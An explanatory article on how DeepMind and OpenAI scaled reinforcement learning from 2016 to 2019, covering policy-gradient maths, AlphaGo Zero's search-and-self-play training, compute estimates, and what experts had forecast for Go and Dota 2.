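# Large-Compute Reinforcement Learning, 2016 to 2019, and the Lesson That Existing Algorithms Scale

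## How reinforcement learning turns computation into skill

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. The method is decades old, but between 2016 and 2019 the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI applied it with far more computation than earlier projects had used. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without studying human games. DeepMind also built IMPALA, which trained a single agent on dozens of tasks at once, and AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects, and in April 2019 its OpenAI Five defeated the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five.

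Many researchers had expected results like these to require new algorithms. Several people who built the systems came to think that computation had been the bottleneck, and some later applied that belief to language models. Judging whether they were right requires a few terms and one equation.

### Rewards, policies and values

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In Go the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Dota 2 the designers added smaller rewards during the game, such as for collecting gold, because a single result after some 20,000 steps gives very little guidance about any one of them.

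Training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.35 to the return at γ = 0.9 and 0.993 at γ = 0.9993. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), the paper on OpenAI Five, converts γ into a time horizon by dividing the length of a step by 1 − γ. OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, so 0.9993 corresponds to roughly three minutes of play.

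A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning adjusts the network's parameters, θ. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus V(s). It is positive when the action is better than the policy's average in that state and negative when it is worse. If the agent is already almost certain to win, a move that keeps it winning therefore has an advantage close to zero.

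### The policy-gradient update

The basic learning rule raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others:

θ ← θ + α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The sign of the advantage A determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude scales the shift. The step size α is a constant that the programmer sets.

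In a simple case with one state and two actions, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives a reward of 0. The policy stores a preference number for each action and converts the two into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of left is e^L / (e^L + e^R). Both preferences start at zero, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the value of the state is 0.5. If the agent tries left, the reward is 1 and the advantage is 0.5. The gradient is +0.5 for the left preference and −0.5 for the right one, so with α = 1 the preferences move to +0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of left rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the agent tries right instead, the advantage is −0.5, and the update produces the same preferences and probabilities. A second update raises the probability of left to 0.69 if the agent picks left and to 0.78 if it picks right. The increase is larger after picking right because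 the reward of 0 is now further below the expected reward of 0.62.

Without the subtraction of V, the raw reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the gradient. Trying left then raises its probability to 0.73 in one update, while trying right changes nothing. The average shift in the preferences is the same as before, but individual updates are noisier. This noise hardly matters with two actions, but it is a large part of the difficulty in a game with thousands of decisions and one winner. One crude way to average it out is to play more games.

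In practice, an agent has to estimate V. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic), which is used to evaluate the policy's choices. After a single step, the critic provides an estimate of the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the new state, so learning can begin before the game ends. However, the critic's errors also affect the policy's updates. IMPALA, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all used actor-critic methods. OpenAI Five used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy. AlphaGo Zero also had a policy and a value function, but it trained the policy to match the results of a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves.

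### Where the experience comes from

The update above assumes that the policy being trained also chose the actions, which makes the data on-policy. When thousands of machines play games in parallel, each uses a copy of the policy that goes out of date during play, so its data becomes off-policy. Extra machines help only if the learner can still use this data. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, compensate for the difference between the policy that generated the data (the behaviour policy) and the one being trained (the target policy) with a reweighting scheme named V-trace. OpenAI's engineers mostly tried to keep the difference small. In an early version of their system, data could be several hours old when it reached the learner, and Berner and colleagues report that the resulting updates were "often useless or destructive".

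In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. This supplies millions of opponents of the right strength, because they improve as the agent does and their number is limited only by the available computing power. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days during its first training run. An agent that adapts to its latest self can forget how to handle older styles of play. To reduce this risk, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its newest version and 20% against earlier ones.

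In imitation learning, the network sees a position from a recorded game and learns to give a high probability to the move the expert made. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, as DeepMind (2017) describes them, began with thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. Imitation gives a fast start, but the supply of records is finite and the network learns to copy the human's move whether it is good or bad. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared imitation with self-play in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using the same network design for both. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play agent overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

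### Where the computation goes

Much of the computation goes into producing experience. A reinforcement learning agent makes its own data, so more processors give it more data per unit of time, whereas a program that learns to classify photographs only gets through a fixed collection faster. Samsami and Alimadad (2020) put this point at the centre of their survey, *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*. IMPALA reached 250,000 frames a second, or about 21 billion a day. For OpenAI Five, running the games, computing the agent's actions in them and updating the network each took about 30% of the money, with overheads making up the rest.

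Each update takes more computation when the network is larger or the batch contains more data. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters, and at the peak a single batch held 2.9 million time steps. A larger network can represent a more complicated policy, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Noise in the gradient estimate was also the problem in the two-action example, on a much smaller scale.

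A program can also use computation to look ahead before each move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated continuations for every move of its training games, taking around 0.4 seconds per move. When Silver and colleagues switched off the search in the finished program and had it play the move the network gave the highest probability, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. During training, the search also produced the moves that the network learned to match, so looking ahead improved the training data too. OpenAI Five did not search and chose each action with one pass through its network.

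### Units and rating scales

Training compute in this literature is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how fast training compute was growing, estimates this figure from hardware and training time. For example, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops. With 5.5 days as the midpoint and an assumed 33% utilisation, the total is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Such estimates are meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

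By the day of its match with the world champions, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. By OpenAI's count, DQN, the DeepMind program that learned Atari games in 2013, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, nearly 30 million times less. Both figures cover only the updates to the network, which made up around 30% of OpenAI Five's costs.

Skill can be measured with the Elo system, which comes from chess. It converts a rating gap of d points into an expected score for the stronger player of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, which was 327 points above AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games. That gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 87%. In a separate 100-game match with longer thinking times, it won 89 games.

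Very large rating gaps are less reliable. The 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with and without search would imply odds of about 200,000 to 1, which nobody can check by playing the games. Gaps also mean different things in different games. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, notes that the best Go program was over 1,500 points above the best humans, while AlphaZero's lead over humans in chess was less than 700. It also calculates that AlphaZero's 64–36 win over Stockfish, a leading chess program, was worth only 100 points. Top chess play is probably closer to perfect than top Go play, which leaves less room for higher ratings.

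OpenAI rated its Dota 2 agents with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On OpenAI's scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a player rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored around 105, and the version of the agent that beat the world champions scored 254. The difference of 149 points is about 18 steps of 8.3 points, where the player at each step beats the one below in about 80% of games. TrueSkill points have no standard conversion to Elo points, so a curve of skill against compute in Dota 2 cannot be plotted on the same axis as one in Go.

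### The claim about scale

Stated precisely, the builders' conclusion is that existing reinforcement learning algorithms, given much more computation, solve problems that researchers thought would need new algorithms. An algorithm counts as existing if its learning rule was published before the project began and the project did not change its core update. The claim would be false for a given system if the system depended on a new core update, or if experts had never expected the problem to need new ideas.

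Berner and colleagues come closest to stating the lesson that existing algorithms scale. They say the key ingredient of OpenAI Five was scaling "existing reinforcement learning systems to unprecedented levels", and they conjecture that the same methods can solve any continuous contest between two teams with opposed interests, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. Silver and colleagues, however, present AlphaGo Zero as a new reinforcement learning algorithm, and Espeholt and colleagues call V-trace novel. Whether the lesson holds for all of these systems is therefore an open question that depends on how much the new algorithms contributed.

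Results from the same laboratories show that algorithms matter, although the lesson that existing algorithms scale is often taken to mean that they don't. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported that better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 since 2012, against a factor of 11 from cheaper hardware under Moore's law. In AlphaGo Zero, two changes to the design of the network were worth around 600 Elo points each. Good ideas can also take very little compute to find. OpenAI estimated that the work that introduced Adam, the optimisation method later used to train OpenAI Five, took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days. The lesson is compatible with all of this because it claims only that the algorithms of the time were already good enough. A better algorithm might still have reached the same skill with less compute.

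The claim also does not imply that scale is enough for general intelligence. Go and Dota 2 have fast simulators and a clear winner, and an agent can replay them millions of times without risk. Most tasks outside games lack at least one of these features. Even within Dota 2, OpenAI Five handled only 17 of the 117 heroes available to human players.

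## What experts expected of Go and Dota before 2016 and 2018

The claim that existing algorithms scale depends partly on what researchers had expected, and most accounts of their expectations were given afterward. A forecast can be wrong about the date, the method or the cost. A program that arrives ten years earlier than forecast, by a familiar method and at enormous expense, supports a different lesson from one that arrives on time by a new method.

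### The date of a win at Go

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Statements made after the announcement about what everyone used to think are recollections, not forecasts.

The most pessimistic forecast in circulation dates from 1997. Two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. *Notch one more for computers* quotes the line. It was a newspaper's guess made almost twenty years before AlphaGo, so it is poor evidence of what researchers believed in 2015.

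David Levy's forecast is better evidence because he had correctly predicted that a chess program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997. For Go, he had long predicted a date of about 2035, and he admitted the error in *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote for HuffPost UK shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that a win was about a decade away. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, recalled in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* a general feeling that it would take "another 10 years or so."

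Other people expected programs to beat the best Go players sooner. In December 2014 MIT Technology Review ran a headline that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. A network by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey probably prompted the headline, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists the two together. The network beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. Miles Brundage, a researcher who tracked AI forecasts, collected more cases in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years off. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best players in four years, which was one year too early.

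Straight-line extrapolations from much the same history had Go programs reaching the top professional level anywhere from 2015 to 2024. Go players measure strength in grades, which run up through the kyu levels to 1-kyu and then from 1-dan upwards, and a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats one stone as one amateur grade. By its conversion, the best program at the end of 1997 played at about 6-kyu, and Crazy Stone played at between 5-dan and 6-dan when it beat a former Japanese champion with a four-stone handicap in March 2013. That is roughly ten grades in fifteen years, and at the same pace the remaining three or four grades to the top professional level would have taken until about 2018. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put recent progress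 at one grade a year but still estimated that it would take about a decade.

The closest thing to a poll from before the announcement is *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), a question opened on the public forecasting site Metaculus on 22 December 2015. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the crowd's probability was 30% before the Fan Hui news and 90% after it. A 30% chance within one year is a much earlier forecast than "a decade away", since the same odds each year would give a more than 50% chance within two years. However, the question required a win over any professional, which is easier than beating Lee Sedol.

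Brundage complained that the claims of a distant victory rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls", and he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. His own examples have the same weakness, since he also chose them after the result, and Bowling's estimate comes from a conversation he recalled a year later. Still, some experts really were pessimistic. Coulom, who was one of them, knew the problem as well as anyone, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said in Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". AlphaGo probably came a few years earlier than the typical expert expected; the figure of ten years reflects the views of the more pessimistic experts.

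### Forecasts for the Lee Sedol match

After the announcement, opinion moved quickly among forecasters and more slowly among Go players. Lee Sedol had studied the October games and judged the program a few levels below him. In February, according to CTV News, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 because AlphaGo had not had time to improve. He said the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, also backed Lee Sedol but said a machine could win within a year or two. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance.

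On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee withdrew his predicted score. He had just heard Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explain how the program worked. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) quotes him as "a little nervous" but still confident of winning. Forecasters on the prediction sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning the match. It won 4–1, which by then was a shock mainly to people who had followed Lee's forecast. After Lee lost the first two games, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* put the chance at 25%, and he won the fourth.

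### The method and the hardware

Go programmers were more mistaken about the method. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained that the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program played out random sequences of moves from a position and counted how often they ended in a win, so it didn't have to judge the position directly. The three programmers thought this was the best solution because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go. Progress had slowed after rapid gains from around 2005, but they believed that programs would eventually match human grandmasters by refining the random search with a little Go knowledge, though they gave no date. They also reported that learning through self-play had not yet proved effective in programs meant to play any game from its rules.

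AlphaGo kept the tree search but added a value network, which estimates from the board alone who is likely to win. In a 2016 thread on the Go programmers' mailing list, titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* after the AlphaGo paper, one member wrote that the network did what computer Go had failed to do for over 20 years. Another pointed out that the idea was already circulating, since a member of the list had tried to train a network on win rates the previous February. Levy had wrongly reasoned that programmers could not make fast progress unless strong players could explain why one position is better than another, which they cannot. AlphaGo did not need those explanations because it could learn from the moves themselves.

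Experts disagreed about whether AlphaGo's method was new. Bart Selman, a computer scientist, called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning with a search algorithm. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Le Roux (2016) that existing methods were "even more powerful than we first thought", which is much closer to the later lesson that existing algorithms scale.

Brundage argued that much of the apparent jump came from hardware. The October match version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, whereas he could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors, but only 8 ordinary ones. In DeepMind's tests, changing the hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 (amateur strength) to well over 3,000 (professional strength). With 48 processors and one graphics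 processor, the smallest set-up tested, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. Brundage thought that the newest version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, might have matched it. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games and 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than any other Go program he knew of.

Brundage then used the same reasoning to forecast the result. DeepMind had measured how extra graphics processors affected AlphaGo's rating at two seconds a move. He extended that trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move and got a rating near 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Since DeepMind was also improving the algorithms, he concluded ten days before the match that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

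This reading explains much of the surprise about the date, but it assumes that the older programs would have gained as much from the same machines. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs kept improving by searching deeper. Tree search changed that in 2006. How much strength a program gains from hardware therefore depends on its algorithm, so discounting AlphaGo's lead for its hardware can also discount some of the algorithm's contribution. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, which would have tested the assumption directly. He also noted that AlphaGo's networks outplayed every earlier program even with tree search switched off. Simon Lucas, a games researcher on the mailing list, could think of no other mature and strongly contested AI problem in which a new system had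 improved so much on its rivals.

Hassabis told reporters before the Lee match that his team had worked on the algorithms since October instead of adding hardware. If so, the gain over those five months did not come simply from buying more machines.

### How much practice counts as winning

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report a proper survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, although it began in May 2016, about two months after Lee's defeat. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Because AlphaGo had already beaten a top Go player, they asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer from the 42 people who received this question was 17.6 years, or around the end of 2033.

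AlphaGo's results do not refute that forecast. The question included an estimate that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee had played 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to one. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which is still about a hundred times Lee's total. The question remains in a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

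For StarCraft II, the median among 24 respondents was six years. Grace and colleagues described the game's continuous time, hidden enemies, long-term plans and huge number of possible actions, but set no limit on training. Researchers expected a program to master this much more complex game with unlimited practice more than a decade before one mastered Go with only as much practice as a human gets. The samples are small and different people answered each question, but by mid-2016 these researchers seem to have regarded the amount of experience as a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the game.

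In early 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, in matches that DeepMind announced the following month. Several of the other predictions he scored in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) were too optimistic. He had given a 70% chance of a superhuman score at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which finding rewards requires difficult exploration, but no system achieved one reliably in 2017. He had also given a 60% chance that a deep learning program would finish in the top three of the annual StarCraft tournament for programs, but the best such entry came fourth.

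One of his successful forecasts depended entirely on how much computation and experience a system could use. He had given an 80% chance that the median score across Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's by the end of 2017. Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computation and experience than the 2016 systems had. The best result he knew of with comparable resources was 223%, from Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped him judge the forecasts, thought the score would not have reached the predicted range if compute had been held constant. A forecaster who extrapolates from past scores without specifying the amount of compute can be right about the date simply because someone used more of it.

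### Long games and Dota 2

The main evidence of what researchers expected of Dota 2 is OpenAI's June 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five. OpenAI wrote that researchers in the field, "including ourselves", had mostly expected that agents could not handle long time horizons without fundamentally new methods. Its example was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy chooses goals that last for many moves and another chooses the individual moves to reach them. In a Dota 2 game of 20,000 moves, a policy that sets a new goal every 200 moves makes only 100 decisions, so it is much easier to work out which of them helped to win the game.

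The belief was reasonable given the published work. With the discount factors in the original PPO paper, a reward lost half its weight within half a second. OpenAI Five trained with half-lives of up to five minutes, 600 times the longest in that paper, without a hierarchy of goals. OpenAI concluded that researchers had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale with a reasonable way of exploring.

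This is the clearest case of a surprise about method, and it fits the lesson about scale better than anything in the Go record. But OpenAI was describing its earlier beliefs after the agent had begun to beat amateur teams, and its result looked more impressive if researchers had widely expected to need new methods. The statement is good evidence of what OpenAI's own team had believed, because the team was admitting a mistake, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the field had believed.

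OpenAI also underestimated its agent in the short run. It arranged practice matches against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional team at the 99th, "expecting to lose soundly", but the agent won two of its first three games against each. OpenAI next aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's main tournament. It warned that it might not succeed but thought it had "a real shot". OpenAI Five lost there and beat the world champions eight months later.

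## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go from search and self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* describes the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, which combined several neural networks with a tree search. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best network from another group. DeepMind then improved a copy of it with the policy-gradient update, playing it against its own earlier versions and rewarding only the result of each game. The improved copy won more than 80% of games against the original. A value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looked ahead along the moves the policy network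 rated most likely. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that only imitated humans than with the stronger copy trained by self-play. According to the paper, this is because people consider several promising moves, while the policy gradient concentrates on one. In the finished program, self-play therefore influenced the search only through the value network. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games, the policy gradient and the rollouts, and learned from the results of its own searches.

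### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero's network receives the positions of the stones now and at the seven previous turns, plus the colour of the player to move. It needs the history because Go forbids some repeated positions. Earlier versions also received features that DeepMind's engineers had designed by hand.

The network has two outputs. The first is a list of 362 probabilities, called the priors, p, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second is a number, v, between −1 and +1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Both outputs use the same stack of 20 residual blocks (40 in a later, larger version). Each block adds its input to its output, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train.

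Training starts from random parameters, so at first neither output carries any information about Go. But the program includes the rules and can score a finished game. Those scores are the only outside information about good play it receives.

### How the search chooses a move

For every move a in a position s, the search stores the prior P, the number of times it has tried the move, N, and the average value of the positions that followed, Q. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest total of

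Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move accumulates visits, so after many simulations the choice depends mostly on Q.

As an illustration, take a position with three candidate moves after 36 simulations, with c = 1:

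| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| B | 0.30 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.138 | 0.338 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.370 |

The next simulation takes move C, which has the lowest prior but the best results so far. It continues by the same rule until it reaches a position outside the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds it to the tree with the new priors. If the position's value is −0.25 for the player choosing between A, B and C, the average for C falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and its total falls to 0.251. The following simulation takes B, whose total is now 0.340.

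If the averages in this example stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 for all 1,600 simulations of a training move, about 219 would go to A, 1,314 to B and 67 to C. The search would therefore favour B, even though the network had given A twice the probability of B.

The selection rule is almost the same as in the 2016 program. The main change to the search is that AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's value, without rollouts. David Silver, who led the project, told reporters that this was like asking one strong expert instead of relying on the games of 100 weak players, according to Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*.

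### Training the network to match the search

Earlier versions of AlphaGo also searched before each move. The new step, as Quanta Magazine (2017) explained it, was to remember the outcome of the search and train on it. AlphaGo Zero turns the visit counts into target probabilities, π. In the example they are 14% for A, 82% for B and 4% for C. Once the game ends, the program also records the result, z, as +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if they lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

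l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.1 in the example and the player went on to win, this term equals 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. It equals 1.16 with the original priors and would fall to 0.57 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with k = 0.0001, penalises large parameters to make the network less likely to memorise its training data.

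Search targets provide much more information than the policy gradient, which gets one result from a game of 150 moves and makes every move by the winner more likely, including the bad ones. Training on search targets corrects the preference for every candidate move at each position. In the example, gradient descent changes the preferences for A, B and C in the proportions −0.46, +0.52 and −0.06, regardless of which move the program plays or who wins. The game's result enters the loss only through the value term.

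Silver and colleagues train the network in a loop. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, so it would play B 82% of the time. After that, it always picks the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors for the current position so that the search may try any legal move. Meanwhile, other machines train the network on batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. A new network no stronger than the old one would pass this test about one time in 40.

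A stronger network gives the search better priors and values, so the same 1,600 simulations find better moves, which become the network's next training targets. Silver and colleagues present this as a form of policy iteration, a method from 1960 that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In *A big step for AI*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Singh calls the training method new but says that it combines "basic and familiar aspects of reinforcement learning". In 2014 another group had already trained a network to copy tree search in Atari games, but the search never used the trained network, so a better network did not improve the search.

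### Results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per player, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tried greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some variations that were new to them. It learned about ladders only much later in training, although people learn these long capturing sequences early on.

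A second run, with the 40-block network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the result in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Hardware at play | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
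| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | One network evaluation per move | 3,055 |

Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's specialised chips for neural networks. The ratings also account for the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high.

The bottom row is the best measure of how much the network had learned from its searches. Without search, it was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, it should score about 37% against that program. Search added another 2,130 points, so the network was far from having learned everything that search could find.

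Training was also unusually steady, without the forgetting that often affects self-play. Silver told reporters that AlphaGo Zero was the project's first "really stable, solid version of reinforcement learning" to learn from scratch.

### What each change contributed

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in its network, its training data and its learning rule, and DeepMind tested the first two separately. To test the network, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same 2 million games, which AlphaGo Zero had already generated. Each design was either plain or residual, and used either one network to predict both moves and the winner or a separate network for each. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and using a joint network added about another 600. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but it was better at predicting the winner, and running one network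 takes less computation than running two.

Together these changes added around 1,200 points, while the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The two figures come from different tournaments, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that network design accounted for much of the improvement. Half of that contribution came from an idea that had already worked in image recognition. However, all four networks learned from games that the best design had produced, so the experiment doesn't show how strong a plain network would have become by learning from its own games.

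A network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves with 54.3% accuracy, against 49.0% for the network trained by three days of self-play. The self-play network, which had become the stronger player of the two within a day, was better at predicting who won the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, lost to it by 89 games to 11. That result is harder to interpret because Master also used hand-designed features and rollouts. Human data was clearly unnecessary, but these results don't establish that starting from it made the program weaker.

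DeepMind did not train the new network with the old policy gradient, so its Go results don't isolate the benefit of learning from search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared learning from search with policy gradient training in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Its algorithm, Expert Iteration, has essentially the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. A tree search (the expert) finds good moves, a network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the new network guides the next search.

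Anthony and colleagues compared Expert Iteration with the policy-gradient method from the 2016 AlphaGo paper, using identical networks and the same starting parameters. Expert Iteration learned faster and reached a higher level for the same number of network evaluations, and its five training runs varied little. They attribute this stability to the search, which covers several replies to each move and so produces plans less specific to the current opponent.

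They also tested whether a network should learn the full distribution of visits or just the most visited move. Both versions predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on the full distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Their explanation is that when two moves are almost equally good, their visit counts are similar, so the network is penalized only slightly for confusing them, whereas training on only the top move penalizes every mistake equally.

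Expert Iteration, which started without any examples of play, won 75% of its Hex games against MoHex 1.0 on a small 9 × 9 board when both programs used 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009, but a newer version was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

Anthony and colleagues published the first version of their paper after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared, so the two groups developed the algorithm independently. By their estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did. A small academic team therefore didn't need DeepMind's resources to find the learning rule and show that it beat the policy gradient. Their experiments don't show how strong the algorithm would have been at full-sized Go with a similarly small budget.

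### Less hardware at play, more in self-play

AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against the idea that computation was the bottleneck. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while using a twelfth as many chips during play. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show the hardware's power rating falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for AlphaGo Zero. They credit "the algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful and efficient. Silver went further at the press briefing, saying that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available".

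In the paper, the 4 and 48 TPUs are the chips that the two programs used in their match, so comparing them leaves out the compute used for training. Singh lists them next to figures for training games and training time, which makes it look as if AlphaGo Zero learned Go on four chips.

By a rough calculation, self-play accounted for well over 99% of the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero. At 150 moves per game, the typical length given in the 2016 paper, 4.9 million games contain 735 million moves. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search, which adds up to more than nine years. To finish in three days, over 1,100 searches had to be running at all times. With 1,600 simulations per move, the network made about 1.2 trillion evaluations during self-play, while the 700,000 training batches contained only 1.4 billion positions. Updating the network on a position takes only a few times more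 computation than evaluating it.

Nature reports that Demis Hassabis estimated the hardware cost at $25 million, and it links that figure to the four TPUs. That would be over $6 million per chip, so the figure probably refers to the machines used in training.

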